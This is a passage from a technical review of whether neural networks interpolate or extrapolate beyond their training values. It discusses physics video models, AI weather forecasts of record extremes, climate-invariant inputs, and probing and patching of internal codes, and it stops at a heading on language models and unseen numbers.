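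Kang and colleagues then removed the middle of the range, training only on speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, which left a gap of 2.5. When the first frames showed a speed inside the gap, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the training bands. A hard lookup table would behave much the same. When they narrowed the gap, or put some of the missing speeds back without adding films, the models got most of the unseen speeds right. But narrowing the gap also makes a lookup table more accurate, so the improvement does not show that the models had begun to use the order of the speeds.

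For two colliding balls, the team left square holes in the grid of starting speeds. Errors inside a hole stayed close to those on the training speeds, provided training speeds surrounded it. This is a test of recombination, because each ball's speed still appeared in training with other speeds of the second ball. It is also easier than it looks. If the balls have masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, the first ball's speed after an elastic collision is

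((*m*₁ − *m*₂)*v*₁ + 2*m*₂*v*₂)/(*m*₁ + *m*₂).

For any two given masses, this is a linear function of the starting speeds, so interpolating between neighbours gives the exact answer.

Kang and colleagues concluded that the models generalise by copying the closest training case. As further evidence, they trained two models on films of balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, then had them continue films of slower balls. The model trained only on balls moving right made the slow balls move too fast. The other, also trained on mirrored films, sometimes made a slow ball turn round and move left.

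The first result fits the conclusion, but the second fits it badly. For a ball moving right at 1.0, the nearest training velocity is 2.5 to the right, a difference of 1.5. The nearest leftward velocity differs by 3.5, so a table that returned the closest velocity would never reverse the ball. The reversals fit the conclusion only if the model measures closeness in some other way, perhaps by speed without direction. They do show that the training films strongly affect what the models generate at unseen speeds, and that these models had not learned that a ball keeps its velocity.

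Kang and colleagues also tested which property a model preserves when a film matches no training case. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 tests. From such pairings, they ranked colour as the most stable property, followed by size, velocity and shape. However, a model trained on only two combinations is very likely to copy them. In more complex scenes of falling and colliding objects, raising the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60 reduced the share of physically implausible films from 67% to 10% on new combinations.

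### When the request has no effect

Kang and colleagues trained small models only on simulated balls. Two studies from 2026 used public video models already trained on large video collections. In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested the copying claim against a rival explanation. In a projectile test, for example, they gave a model a picture of a disc and a prompt specifying the strength of gravity. They then tracked the disc in the generated video and calculated the strength of gravity from its path.

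Suppose the request is *θ*, and the edge of the familiar range is *θ*ₑ. Under the copying explanation, a request above *θ*ₑ gives a film with the value *θ*ₑ. Under the rival one, the film moves towards a single default value *θ*₀, such as Earth's gravity:

result = *α*·*θ* + (1 − *α*)·*θ*₀.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested three models on six quantities, including friction and the bounciness of a ball. In the eight cases with enough usable videos, neither formula could predict the results for requests left out of the fit. In five of these cases, the outcome depended almost entirely on the sampling seed, which sets the random noise that generation starts from. For example, the model CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² with one sampling seed and about 7.1 m/s² with another, whether the prompt asked for 5 or 15.

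The tracking method recovered the true values almost perfectly on films from a physics simulator, so tracking errors do not explain the findings. But many of the generated films were unusable. In 10 of the 18 combinations of model and quantity, the method could not fit the motion in any film. Only five combinations had enough films to estimate how the result changed with the request, and only one estimate was precise enough to show that any effect was small. The models are also older releases, and the plain synthetic scenes were probably unlike their training videos.

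The study's results contradict the idea that these models pick the familiar value nearest to the request, but they are much weaker evidence about held-out values. The models also failed to follow requests for ordinary gravity, so the failure does not depend on whether a value is rare. Each film could still resemble some training film, selected by the noise instead of the prompt. The public text-to-image models failed similarly on size, and in both studies the models received the requested amount as text.

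### A swinging lamp that obeys the pendulum equation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, gave their models much better information. They trained small additions to six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated films of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. The models received the first frame and the movement of the ceiling, and had to generate the lamp's swing. Training used only the standard loss for such models, with no penalty for breaking a law of physics. Before this training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

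One of the laws they tested concerns how long a swing takes. A pendulum released at an angle *θ*₀, in radians, has a period of about

*T*·(1 + *θ*₀²/16),

where *T* is its period for very small swings. From 10° to 60°, the exact period grows by 7.1%. This effect was barely present in training, where it accounted for only 0.74% as much squared movement as the swing itself. Yet after seeing two seconds of a true swing, five of the six models produced periods that grew with the angle. To check whether they were copying the period from those two seconds, Li and colleagues replaced them with a false swing whose period did not depend on the angle. The effect shrank only slightly.

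Only Wan reproduced the effect from a single starting frame, and it did so with three of four sampling seeds. Two other models left a lamp released at 60° hanging motionless in the air. A failed video may therefore mean that the model could not infer the starting state, even if it can continue the motion correctly once it has that state.

The direct test of held-out values varied the pendulum's length. Training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 m, and the most extreme test lengths were 0.70 and 1.76 m. Li and colleagues found the length that best explained each generated swing. For Wan and two other models, this length was outside the training range, on the correct side, in every test. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. Neither a hard lookup table nor a soft one with positive weights could produce a length outside the training range.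 The models also took the length from the picture, since the swings still followed the true lengths when Li and colleagues supplied the same wrong number for every lamp.

Li and colleagues present this as evidence against the copying that Kang and colleagues reported. But Kang's models were trained only on the simulated films, whereas Wan was pretrained on a great deal of other video, perhaps including lamps and swings of every length. Two comparison models, which Li and colleagues trained on the pendulum films without a pretrained generator, help separate these explanations. Their error on ordinary swings was about half of Wan's, and after two seconds of true motion they too showed the longer period at large angles. But their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan's did in all 36.

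Even the models without pretraining therefore do more than copy, since copying would never produce a length outside the training range. Copying does describe much of what happens when training covers two narrow bands of speed and nothing in between. Distance from the training range also matters. Li's longest pendulum was 17% longer than any in training, and Sethi's networks managed circles 20% larger, while Kang's slowest balls moved at less than half the lowest training speed.

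Pretraining clearly helped Wan with the held-out pendulum lengths. It may have given the model a more general representation of length and motion, or the pretraining footage may have included pendulums of those lengths. To find out which, someone would have to pretrain a video model on footage known to contain no pendulums of those lengths.

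## Weather and climate models beyond their training range

Researchers can test AI weather models on values absent from the training data without having to withhold any data themselves. The models train on archives of past weather, and a warming climate then brings conditions that the archives do not contain. Instruments record what happened, which gives researchers something to check the forecasts against. Researchers also know what is in the main archive, whereas they can rarely search the footage used to train a commercial video model.

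### Training on one climate or on two

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns 50 to 100 km wide, which is too coarse to simulate clouds directly. In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a network to estimate the clouds' effects. For each column, the network took 94 numbers, mostly temperature, humidity and wind at 30 heights, and predicted how fast each layer would warm and moisten. The training data came from a detailed cloud simulation of an imaginary planet covered by water. Rasp and colleagues then ran the network inside a climate model and warmed the sea by up to 4 °C, in 1 °C steps.

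The network trained on the original climate failed in much warmer ones. At 4 °C of warming, the belt of strong heating near the equator faded in its output. A second network, trained only on the warmest climate, did well at the equator of the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. A third network, trained on half a year of data from each of these two climates, worked in both and in the climates between them, which were absent from its training data.

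Comparing the first and third networks separates extrapolation from interpolation unusually cleanly, because they had the same design, a year of training data each and the same test climates, and differed only in where their training values lay.

However, the interpolation was easier than it sounds. In the two training climates, the sea on this planet ranges from 2 °C at the poles to 29 °C at its warmest, and from 6 to 33 °C after 4 °C of warming. With 2 °C of warming it ranges from 4 to 31 °C, which the training climates cover completely. The network processes one column at a time, so its inputs probably included few held-out temperatures, and most columns in the new climate resembled columns from training.

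### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately held out extreme values when training FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

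Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For a control dataset, they removed the same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without such storms. They trained five networks with different random seeds on each dataset and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

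The networks trained on all the data and the control networks forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong tropical storms followed the strengthening for about a day, until the pressure neared 988 hPa. Their forecast pressure then fell much more slowly and barely got below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already past the threshold, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Similarly, when balls moved at speeds absent from the training data, Kang and Yue's video models shifted those speeds towards the training speeds.

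The networks went slightly past their training range, predicting tropical pressures below the 988 hPa at which a hard lookup table would have stopped. This would be of little use to a forecaster, since they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm where a Category 5 one arrived. Ordinary scores didn't reveal the problem, because these networks did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms.

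The reduced training data still included some pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. Those storms get their energy differently from tropical ones, and their winds rise much less as the pressure falls. The networks needed to combine a familiar pressure with the structure of a tropical storm but did not.

Sun and colleagues also trained networks without strong storms from just one basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, and these generalised better. When tested in the basin where they had seen no strong storms, they forecast strengthening for every storm, and many forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. In 3 of 13 Western Pacific cases, they matched the networks trained on all the data. Training on strong Atlantic storms thus helped the networks forecast strong Pacific ones, even though the inputs implicitly reveal the location. The forecasts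 were still worse overall than with full training, which Sun and colleagues suggest is because the networks had seen fewer strong storms. This is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about half of the removals, but less so for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only 9%.

The experiment tested one model on one type of extreme event. The researchers chose that model partly because newer ones need much more computing power to train. They expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way, since these learn similarly, but none of the studies discussed here repeats the experiment on the newest models.

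### Forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Trained models can be tested on record-breaking weather without retraining, as Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) did with AI models in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), defines a record as a value beyond any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

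Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather in 2020. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and the difference was largest for forecasts of a few days or less.

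The AI models also consistently forecast record heat as too cool, record cold as too warm and record wind as too weak, and they forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records, whatever the margin, and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares the AI models' behaviour to an "implicit ceiling" at values already observed.

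A ceiling on the model's forecasts would produce such errors, but so would forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a model does the latter and can predict 90% of the variance in temperature. If temperatures follow a bell curve, its forecasts will be too low by an average of 1 °C for days that turn out 10 °C above normal, and by 1.5 °C for days 15 °C above normal. This error grows linearly and doesn't depend on the limits of the training data. A fixed ceiling at the old record would add 1 °C of error for each degree above that record, so the slope of the error matters as well as its direction.

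A local record is also a weak example of a held-out value. Sun and colleagues point out that AI weather models usually scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a temperature new to London in July may match an input value already in the training data from Madrid. The record is then closer to a new combination of a known temperature with a place and month in which it had not occurred.

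### The replies of 2026

Zhang co-wrote one of the follow-up studies, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026). It compares HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022, using the same verification data for all four. The table gives the number of records each model forecast, divided by the number that occurred.

| Records | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | Aurora |
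|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.52 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Cold | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Wind | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

HRES missed 47% of the heat records, and 65% of the records it forecast were false alarms. Aurora missed 73%, but 29% of the records it forecast were false alarms. HRES did best on a score computed only on days when a record occurred, as Zhang's team had found, but that score ignores false alarms. On a score that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, the AI models did much better than HRES at longer forecast lengths.

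Biegert and colleagues also rescaled each model's forecasts to fit the observations as well as possible without changing the order of the forecasts. By this measure, the four models carried roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. This counts against a hard ceiling, because if a model gave the same forecast for every very hot day, no rescaling could separate the record days from the rest. The AI forecasts seem to keep much of the order of extreme events but place them too close together. The rescaling used the test data, so a forecaster could not have applied it in advance.

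Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object to comparing HRES with AI models trained on squared error, because those models predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them. They attribute much of the reported weakness of AI models to this mismatch.

The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Let *m* be the average of the possible outcomes, *v* their variance and *y* what actually happens. Forecasting *m* gives a squared error of (*m* − *y*)². Picking one possible outcome at random gives (*m* − *y*)² + *v* on average, which is larger, even on record days. Something else must therefore explain HRES's lead on those days. HRES may have better information about some places. It also forecasts too many heat records, which helps when only record days are scored.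 The verification data come from the same forecasting system as HRES, which Biegert and colleagues acknowledge gives it a slight advantage. The AI models may also have a real weakness at unfamiliar values.

Wessel and colleagues avoid the mismatch by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two newer AI models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Depending on the forecast length, between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. On records, the AI ensembles' average forecast was off by 1.4 to 2.9 °C, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 °C for the physics-based ensemble.

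A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, so most of that gap came from forecasts that were too low or too narrowly spread. The AI models still gave better probabilities of a record after the correction. WeatherNext 2 also forecast records about as often as they occurred, which is hard to explain if its forecasts cannot exceed the old local record.

How the AI and physics-based models rank depends partly on which data their forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, they kept a smaller advantage, missing 50% to 52% of records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues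 say the AI models may still be limited in how far they can extrapolate, but that any such limits do not currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones.

The newer models predict the position of tropical cyclones better than their strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds. Both models were first trained on ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds, and their winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on operational data. The models may therefore be reproducing an error in their training data rather than failing to generalise beyond it.

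### Inputs that stay in range as the climate warms

One remedy for a network that fails because its inputs leave the training range is to choose inputs that stay within it. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, using the same task as Rasp's team and, in part, the same water-covered planet. They trained networks on a climate 4 °C colder than the original and tested them on one 4 °C warmer than the original.

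Humidity shows how the method works. Specific humidity, *q*, is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Air at a given temperature and pressure can normally hold only up to a saturation value, *q*ₛ, which rises steeply with temperature. At sea level, it is about 20 grams at 25 °C and 32 grams at 33 °C. Suppose these are the warmest temperatures in the cold and the warm climate. Air at 33 °C that is 80% saturated then contains about 26 grams, more than any air in the training data. Relative humidity is

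*r* = *q*/*q*ₛ,

which is 0.8 here. The training data contain plenty of air at 80% of saturation, so a request for extrapolation in *q* has become one for a familiar value of *r*. Like Webb's context normalisation, the change of variable gives the later layers a familiar input, but here the divisor comes from a law of physics instead of from the other pictures in a question.

Beucler and colleagues replaced two more inputs. They used the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air instead of temperature, and they divided the heat carried by evaporation by a measure of how far the near-surface air was from saturation. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted heating and moistening, in W²/m⁴.

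| Method, trained on the cold climate | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, original inputs, with standard methods against overfitting | 205 | 3,225 |
| Network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 |

In the warm climate, the ordinary network did far worse than a straight-line fit, and standard methods against overfitting increased its error further. Rewriting the inputs removed most of the error. Changing the humidity input alone cut the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten. A network trained directly on the warm climate with the original inputs had an error of 362.

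Beucler and colleagues cite two networks that carried over well to a warmer climate without such help, one for ocean currents and one for thunderstorms. Both relied heavily on speeds and on how speeds vary from place to place, which warming hardly changes.

The remedy requires knowing, before training, which changes in the inputs matter to the answer. Here that meant knowing how saturation depends on temperature, and that cloud formation depends more on how close air is to saturation than on how much vapour it contains. Beucler and colleagues derived the candidate variables from physics, but chose among them by testing how well networks trained on the cold climate worked in the original one, so they used some data from a warmer climate than the training one, though not from the warmest.

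The new variable for evaporation also works less well over land, where evaporation does not follow the same law. When networks trained on the water planet were applied to a planet with continents, the rewritten inputs reduced the error from 1,098 to 297. Standard methods against overfitting did slightly better alone, reducing it to 258, and combining the two reduced it to 224. Beucler and colleagues measured all these errors one prediction at a time, whereas Rasp's team had run their networks inside a climate model for years of simulated time, where each prediction changes the inputs to the next and small errors can build up.

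## Testing the internal code directly

A network's output depends on both its code and its readout, so researchers cannot tell from the output alone which one caused a success or failure at a held-out value. They can, however, record the code while the network processes that value. They can also change the code while keeping the input fixed and see how the readout responds.

For example, a network might take a picture of a circle and output its radius as a number. Its training circles have radii of 5 to 8 and 17 to 20 pixels, and the held-out radius is 11 pixels.

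### Training a probe on some values and testing it on others

A probe is a small model trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. Most probes are linear. If the code for a picture is the list of numbers *c*, the estimate is *u*·*c* + *b*, and researchers choose *u* and *b* to fit the codes for the eight training radii. A probe could fit those eight well even if the codes were random, so the informative result is its estimate for 11 pixels, the radius left out of training. That estimate will be accurate only if the code for 11 pixels follows the pattern of the other eight.

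Suppose the network gives every radius an unrelated code, so that any two codes have a dot product of zero. The probe with the smallest weights that fit the eight radii then outputs their average, 12.5, plus a correction for each familiar code. A new code gets no correction, so the estimate is 12.5 for every held-out radius, which is off by 1.5 pixels when the radius is 11. If a hard lookup table gave 11 the same code as 8, the probe would return 8. A soft lookup table has an ordered code, so it would pass the test.

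Whether a value was in the probe's training data is easy to confuse with whether it was in the network's. The table shows what a correct estimate means in each case.

| | Probe trained on the value | Probe not trained on the value |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the value | The code distinguishes a familiar value | The code puts a familiar value in order |
| Network not trained on the value | The code distinguishes an unseen value | The code puts an unseen value in order |

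*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the top right cell, though with words instead of amounts. The researchers fitted a formula to the codes of sentences, leaving out every sentence with "scientist" as its subject, and the formula still worked for those sentences. But the language model's own training data surely included sentences with "scientist" as the subject. Only the bottom right cell tests the network's own generalisation, and filling it requires control over the network's training data.

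A probe may succeed there even if training contributed nothing. In our example, the pixels between 8 and 17 from the centre are all off for the small training circles and all on for the large ones. A linear probe applied to the raw picture would spread the increase from 8 to 17 evenly over those pixels, and would estimate 10.3 for an 11-pixel circle without using a network. Researchers should therefore run the same probe on the input and on an untrained network.

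Some probes are classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of values and do not need an ordered code. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) built classifiers from a formula that gives each symbol its own vector and assumes no order among the symbols. These classifiers did about as well as ordinary trained probes.

### Comparing distances between codes

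Researchers can also compare codes without fitting a probe. They average the codes for each radius over many pictures, so that the effects of position and colour cancel out, and measure the distance between each pair of averages. In an analog code, the distance should grow with the difference in radius. If the codes are unrelated and have equal length, all the distances are the same. In a hard lookup table, the distance between the codes for radii 11 and 8 is zero.

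Raw pictures can pass this test too, since circles with radii of 12 and 13 pixels differ in about 79 pixels, and circles with radii of 12 and 16 pixels differ in about 352. An ordered code can also fail it. One example is a sinusoidal code with two pairs of numbers, one turning by 36° per step and the other by 72°. The cosine similarity between two of its codes, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, changes with the distance between the values as follows.

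| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.56 | −0.25 | −0.56 | −0.25 | 0 |

The code passes through all ten values in order before it repeats, yet values five steps apart have more similar codes than values three steps apart. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found this rebound in similarity, which they call ringing, in a language model's codes for its position in a line of text. They attribute it to packing many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. The order of the values can still be recovered from distances along the curve, but not from straight-line distances.

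Distances also give every direction equal weight, whereas the readout may ignore most of them.

### Changing the code

An intervention can move the code to an intermediate point. If *c*₈ and *c*₁₇ are the codes for 8 and 17 pixels, the experimenter replaces the network's code with

*c*′ = (1 − *t*)·*c*₈ + *t*·*c*₁₇,

and records the output as *t* goes from 0 to 1. With an evenly spaced code and a linear readout, *t* = ⅓ gives 11 pixels. A hard lookup table still gives 8, and a soft one with a width of 3 pixels gives 8.6.

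A network can pass this test without interpolating between radii itself. If every radius has an unrelated code and the readout is linear, *t* = ⅓ also gives ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 17 = 11, because the experimenter has interpolated by mixing two stored codes. It is safer to take the network's own code for an 11-pixel circle and insert it while the network is processing a different circle.

Inserting a code from another run is called swapping or patching. If the output changes to match the inserted value, the readout uses that part of the code. But a code that represents values as an unordered list also passes this test. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse lists of six symbols, then replaced the networks' codes with ones calculated from their formula. The networks still produced the correct list 99.97% of the time. Showing that the code orders its values requires swapping in unseen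 values or examining the pattern of errors when swaps fail.

### Swapping counts between runs

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) looked at such errors. The networks received between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols, then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of response symbols before stopping. Totals of 4, 9, 14 and 17 never occurred in training. The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two standard designs. Their running codes usually had 128 numbers.

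To swap a count, Grant and colleagues multiplied the code *h* by a rotation matrix *Q*, giving *z* = *Qh*. They replaced some entries of *z* with the corresponding entries from another run, rotated the result back and let the network continue. They trained *Q* on 10,000 swaps to make the network behave as if only its count had changed, and tested it on new swaps. For example, one run has just produced its single response symbol and is about to stop, while another has received three demonstration symbols. After a successful swap, the network in the first run produces exactly three more responses.

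When several demonstration symbols were in use, swaps based on a single count that goes up during the demonstration and down during the response worked 95% of the time in the GRUs and 99% in the LSTMs. Swaps based on separate counts for the two phases worked only 42% to 54% of the time. In a small LSTM, the activity of two units visibly followed the count, which suggested that they stored it, but swapping both worked in only 40% of trials.

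The success rate of the swaps fell fairly smoothly as the counts got larger, and as the inserted count got further from the one it replaced. Grant and colleagues conclude that the networks represent the count as a graded quantity, even though the task involves only whole numbers. People show similar effects when they compare numbers.

The errors at large counts could also arise because those counts were rarer in training, an explanation that Grant and colleagues raise in part. A network passes through 1 whenever it counts, but reaches 20 for only one of the sixteen training totals. The swaps used to train *Q* favoured small counts in the same way. This imbalance could produce the errors even if the network stored counts as a list of unrelated codes. It could also explain part of the distance effect, because two counts can differ by 15 only if one of them is at least 15.

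The held-out totals are also weaker evidence than they seem. The networks were over 99% correct on a test that included them, whereas a hard lookup table would have produced a neighbouring total. But a network that counts to 10 already passes through 9. The only new thing was that the trigger arrived when the count was at 9, which is closer to recombination than to interpolation.

A more flexible search can support more than one account of what the same network computes. When demonstrations and responses used the same symbol, count swaps in the GRUs worked only 37% of the time using a rotation. Allowing any invertible linear transformation raised this to 99%, but swaps that assumed two separate counts then also worked 97% to 98% of the time. Grant and colleagues accept that the flexible version is less useful for identifying what a network computes.

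They also trained two-layer transformers, which solved the task without a running count. Replacing the whole code at the latest position with one from another run left the answer unchanged in 96% of trials. These networks seem to recalculate the total at every step, adding 1 for each demonstration symbol and subtracting 1 for each response, which their answers alone would not have shown.

### Producing time intervals outside the training range

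*Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds* (Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues, 2023) trained recurrent networks of 1,000 units to wait for a set time after a signal. The output had to rise steadily and cross a threshold when that time was up. The four training intervals ranged from 800 to 1,550 milliseconds. In one task, the level of a constant input specified the interval. In another, the network had to measure the time between two pulses and reproduce it after a delay.

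Some of the networks had low-rank connections. The strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i* was

*J*ᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵣ *m*ᵢ⁽ʳ⁾·*n*ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾,

where *N* is the number of units and the sum has only *R* terms. With *R* = 2, training adjusts 4,000 numbers instead of a million connections, and the activity that the connections generate stays in a plane.

All the networks interpolated. The constant input rose linearly with the interval, so a straight line between training values would also have worked. Outside the training range, the networks behaved very differently.

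| Information about the interval | Low-rank networks | Unrestricted networks |
|---|---|---|
| Level of a constant input | Interval keeps changing with the level | Output stops rising steadily |
| Time between two pulses | Interval stops near the longest trained one | Interval stops near the longest trained one |
| Two pulses, plus a constant input for the range | Range of intervals shifts with an unseen input level | Range barely shifts |

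The results depended on both the connections and the constant input. Beiran and colleagues could see why because the activity of a low-rank network fits in a few dimensions. When the constant input specified the interval, the activity travelled along a ring, and its position on the ring represented the time since the signal. Changing the input level moved the ring sideways without changing its shape, and changed how fast the activity went round it. This pattern continued for levels outside the training range.

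In the task with pulses alone, the network stored the measured interval as a position on a short curve. Any interval beyond the training range ended up at one end of the curve. The code is therefore analog inside the training range but saturates at its edge, where its output looks the same as a hard lookup table's.

Beiran and colleagues then tested their explanation by altering the weights through which the constant input entered. The networks performed almost as well as before with only the part of these weights aligned with the low-rank connections, but failed completely with only the part at right angles to those connections.

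Beiran and colleagues used "extrapolation" to mean any smooth, steadily changing output beyond the training range, which is a weaker standard than producing the correct interval. They also note that other ways of restricting a network's activity might work as well as low-rank connections.

### A curved code that later layers use

Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document correctly, a model must compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which doesn't include these numbers.

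The team rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe estimated the character count in the current line with an *R*² of 0.985. Despite this good linear fit, the average codes for the 150 counts formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Even with such a high *R*², the probe's typical error would be about five characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, which is enough to misjudge whether a word fits.

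To test whether the model uses the curve, the team took a line with 42 characters, subtracted the average code for 42 from the model's activity and added the average code for another count. This swap changed the model's prediction of a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

They also worked out how the model compares the count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A sinusoidal code with one pair of numbers shows why this works. Let θ be the angle per character. If the head rotates the code for a count *i* by θ*d*, its dot product with the code for a width *k* is

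cos(θ(*i* + *d* − *k*)).

This is highest when *k* − *i* = *d*, so the head responds when *d* characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 120 characters wide. If each amount were a single number, the head could only multiply the two, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking at a particular distance. One head cannot distinguish every distance (one gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left), so the model combines several heads with different values of *d*.

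This is strong evidence that a readout uses the order and spacing of a code, since the same rotation works for every width. But the experiment did not test held-out values. The team inserted only codes for counts that the model had already learned, since its training text must have contained lines of all these lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues say their first attempts, which used only probes and swaps, went badly. They had not yet realised that the model represents the current count and the line width separately, so they trained probes on a mixture of the two. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on openly available models, also found components whose response peaks at one position in the line and shows no simple linear trend.

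### Moving along the curve

The intervention that moves between two codes is harder to interpret when the codes lie on a curve, because a straight path between them leaves the curve. In a sinusoidal code with 36° per step, the midpoint between the codes for 2 and 6 points in the same direction as the code for 4 but is only 31% as long. The network may never have produced such a code, so a strange output does not prove that the code lacks order.

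*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes such a case in a language model whose predictions formed a bell curve around 300. Moving the model's internal code in a straight line towards the codes for 700 brought the average prediction to 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. Moving it along the curve that runs through the codes for intermediate averages also brought the average to 500, but kept the spread close to its original size.

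*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applied the idea to weekdays, months, ages and letters in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. It fitted one curve to the model's codes and another to its output probabilities. For weekdays and months, distances along the two curves nearly matched, which supports a graded readout. But because there is no day between Thursday and Friday, an intermediate code can only shift probability from one word to the other, as a soft lookup table would.

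Pictures allow a stricter test because they can show intermediate amounts. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the intermediate stages of ordered visual concepts in text-to-image models lay off the straight line between the two extremes, so it steers along a curved path. However, an experimenter who fits a curve through known codes is doing the interpolating for the network, as is one who mixes two codes. Good pictures along the curve show that the readout responds gradually, but the network might still give an unseen request a code that isn't on the curve.

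### Combining the tests

The next table returns to the network trained on radii of 5 to 8 and 17 to 20 pixels, and compares four possible designs.

| Code and readout | Probe's estimate for an 11-pixel circle | Distances between codes | Output when the code moves a third of the way from 8 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated codes, linear readout | 12.5 | All equal | 11 |
| Ordered, evenly spaced code, hard lookup | 11 | Grow with the difference | 8 |
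| Ordered, evenly spaced code, soft lookup (width of 3 pixels) | 11 | Grow with the difference | 8.6 |
| Ordered, evenly spaced code, linear readout | 11 | Grow with the difference | 11 |

Probes and distances show whether a network has an ordered code, but they give the same results for all three networks that have one. The experimenter can move the code to see how the readout uses it, but this does not distinguish a linear readout of an ordered code from a linear readout of unrelated codes. Only the last design gives 11 in both tests. To rule out every soft lookup table, the experimenter still needs to test a value whose correct answer lies outside the stored range.

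Among these studies, Beiran and colleagues come closest to doing all of this. They chose the training values, tested input levels the network had never received, traced those levels through the network's internal code and altered the connection their explanation depended on. They could do this because their networks were small and trained from scratch.

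## Language models and unseen numbers

Outsiders can rarely find out which numbers a large language model has seen in training. It is also unclear what should count as an unseen number, because text presents numbers as strings of symbols, and a new string can stand for an amount the model has already seen written another way.

### Tokens, strings and magnitudes

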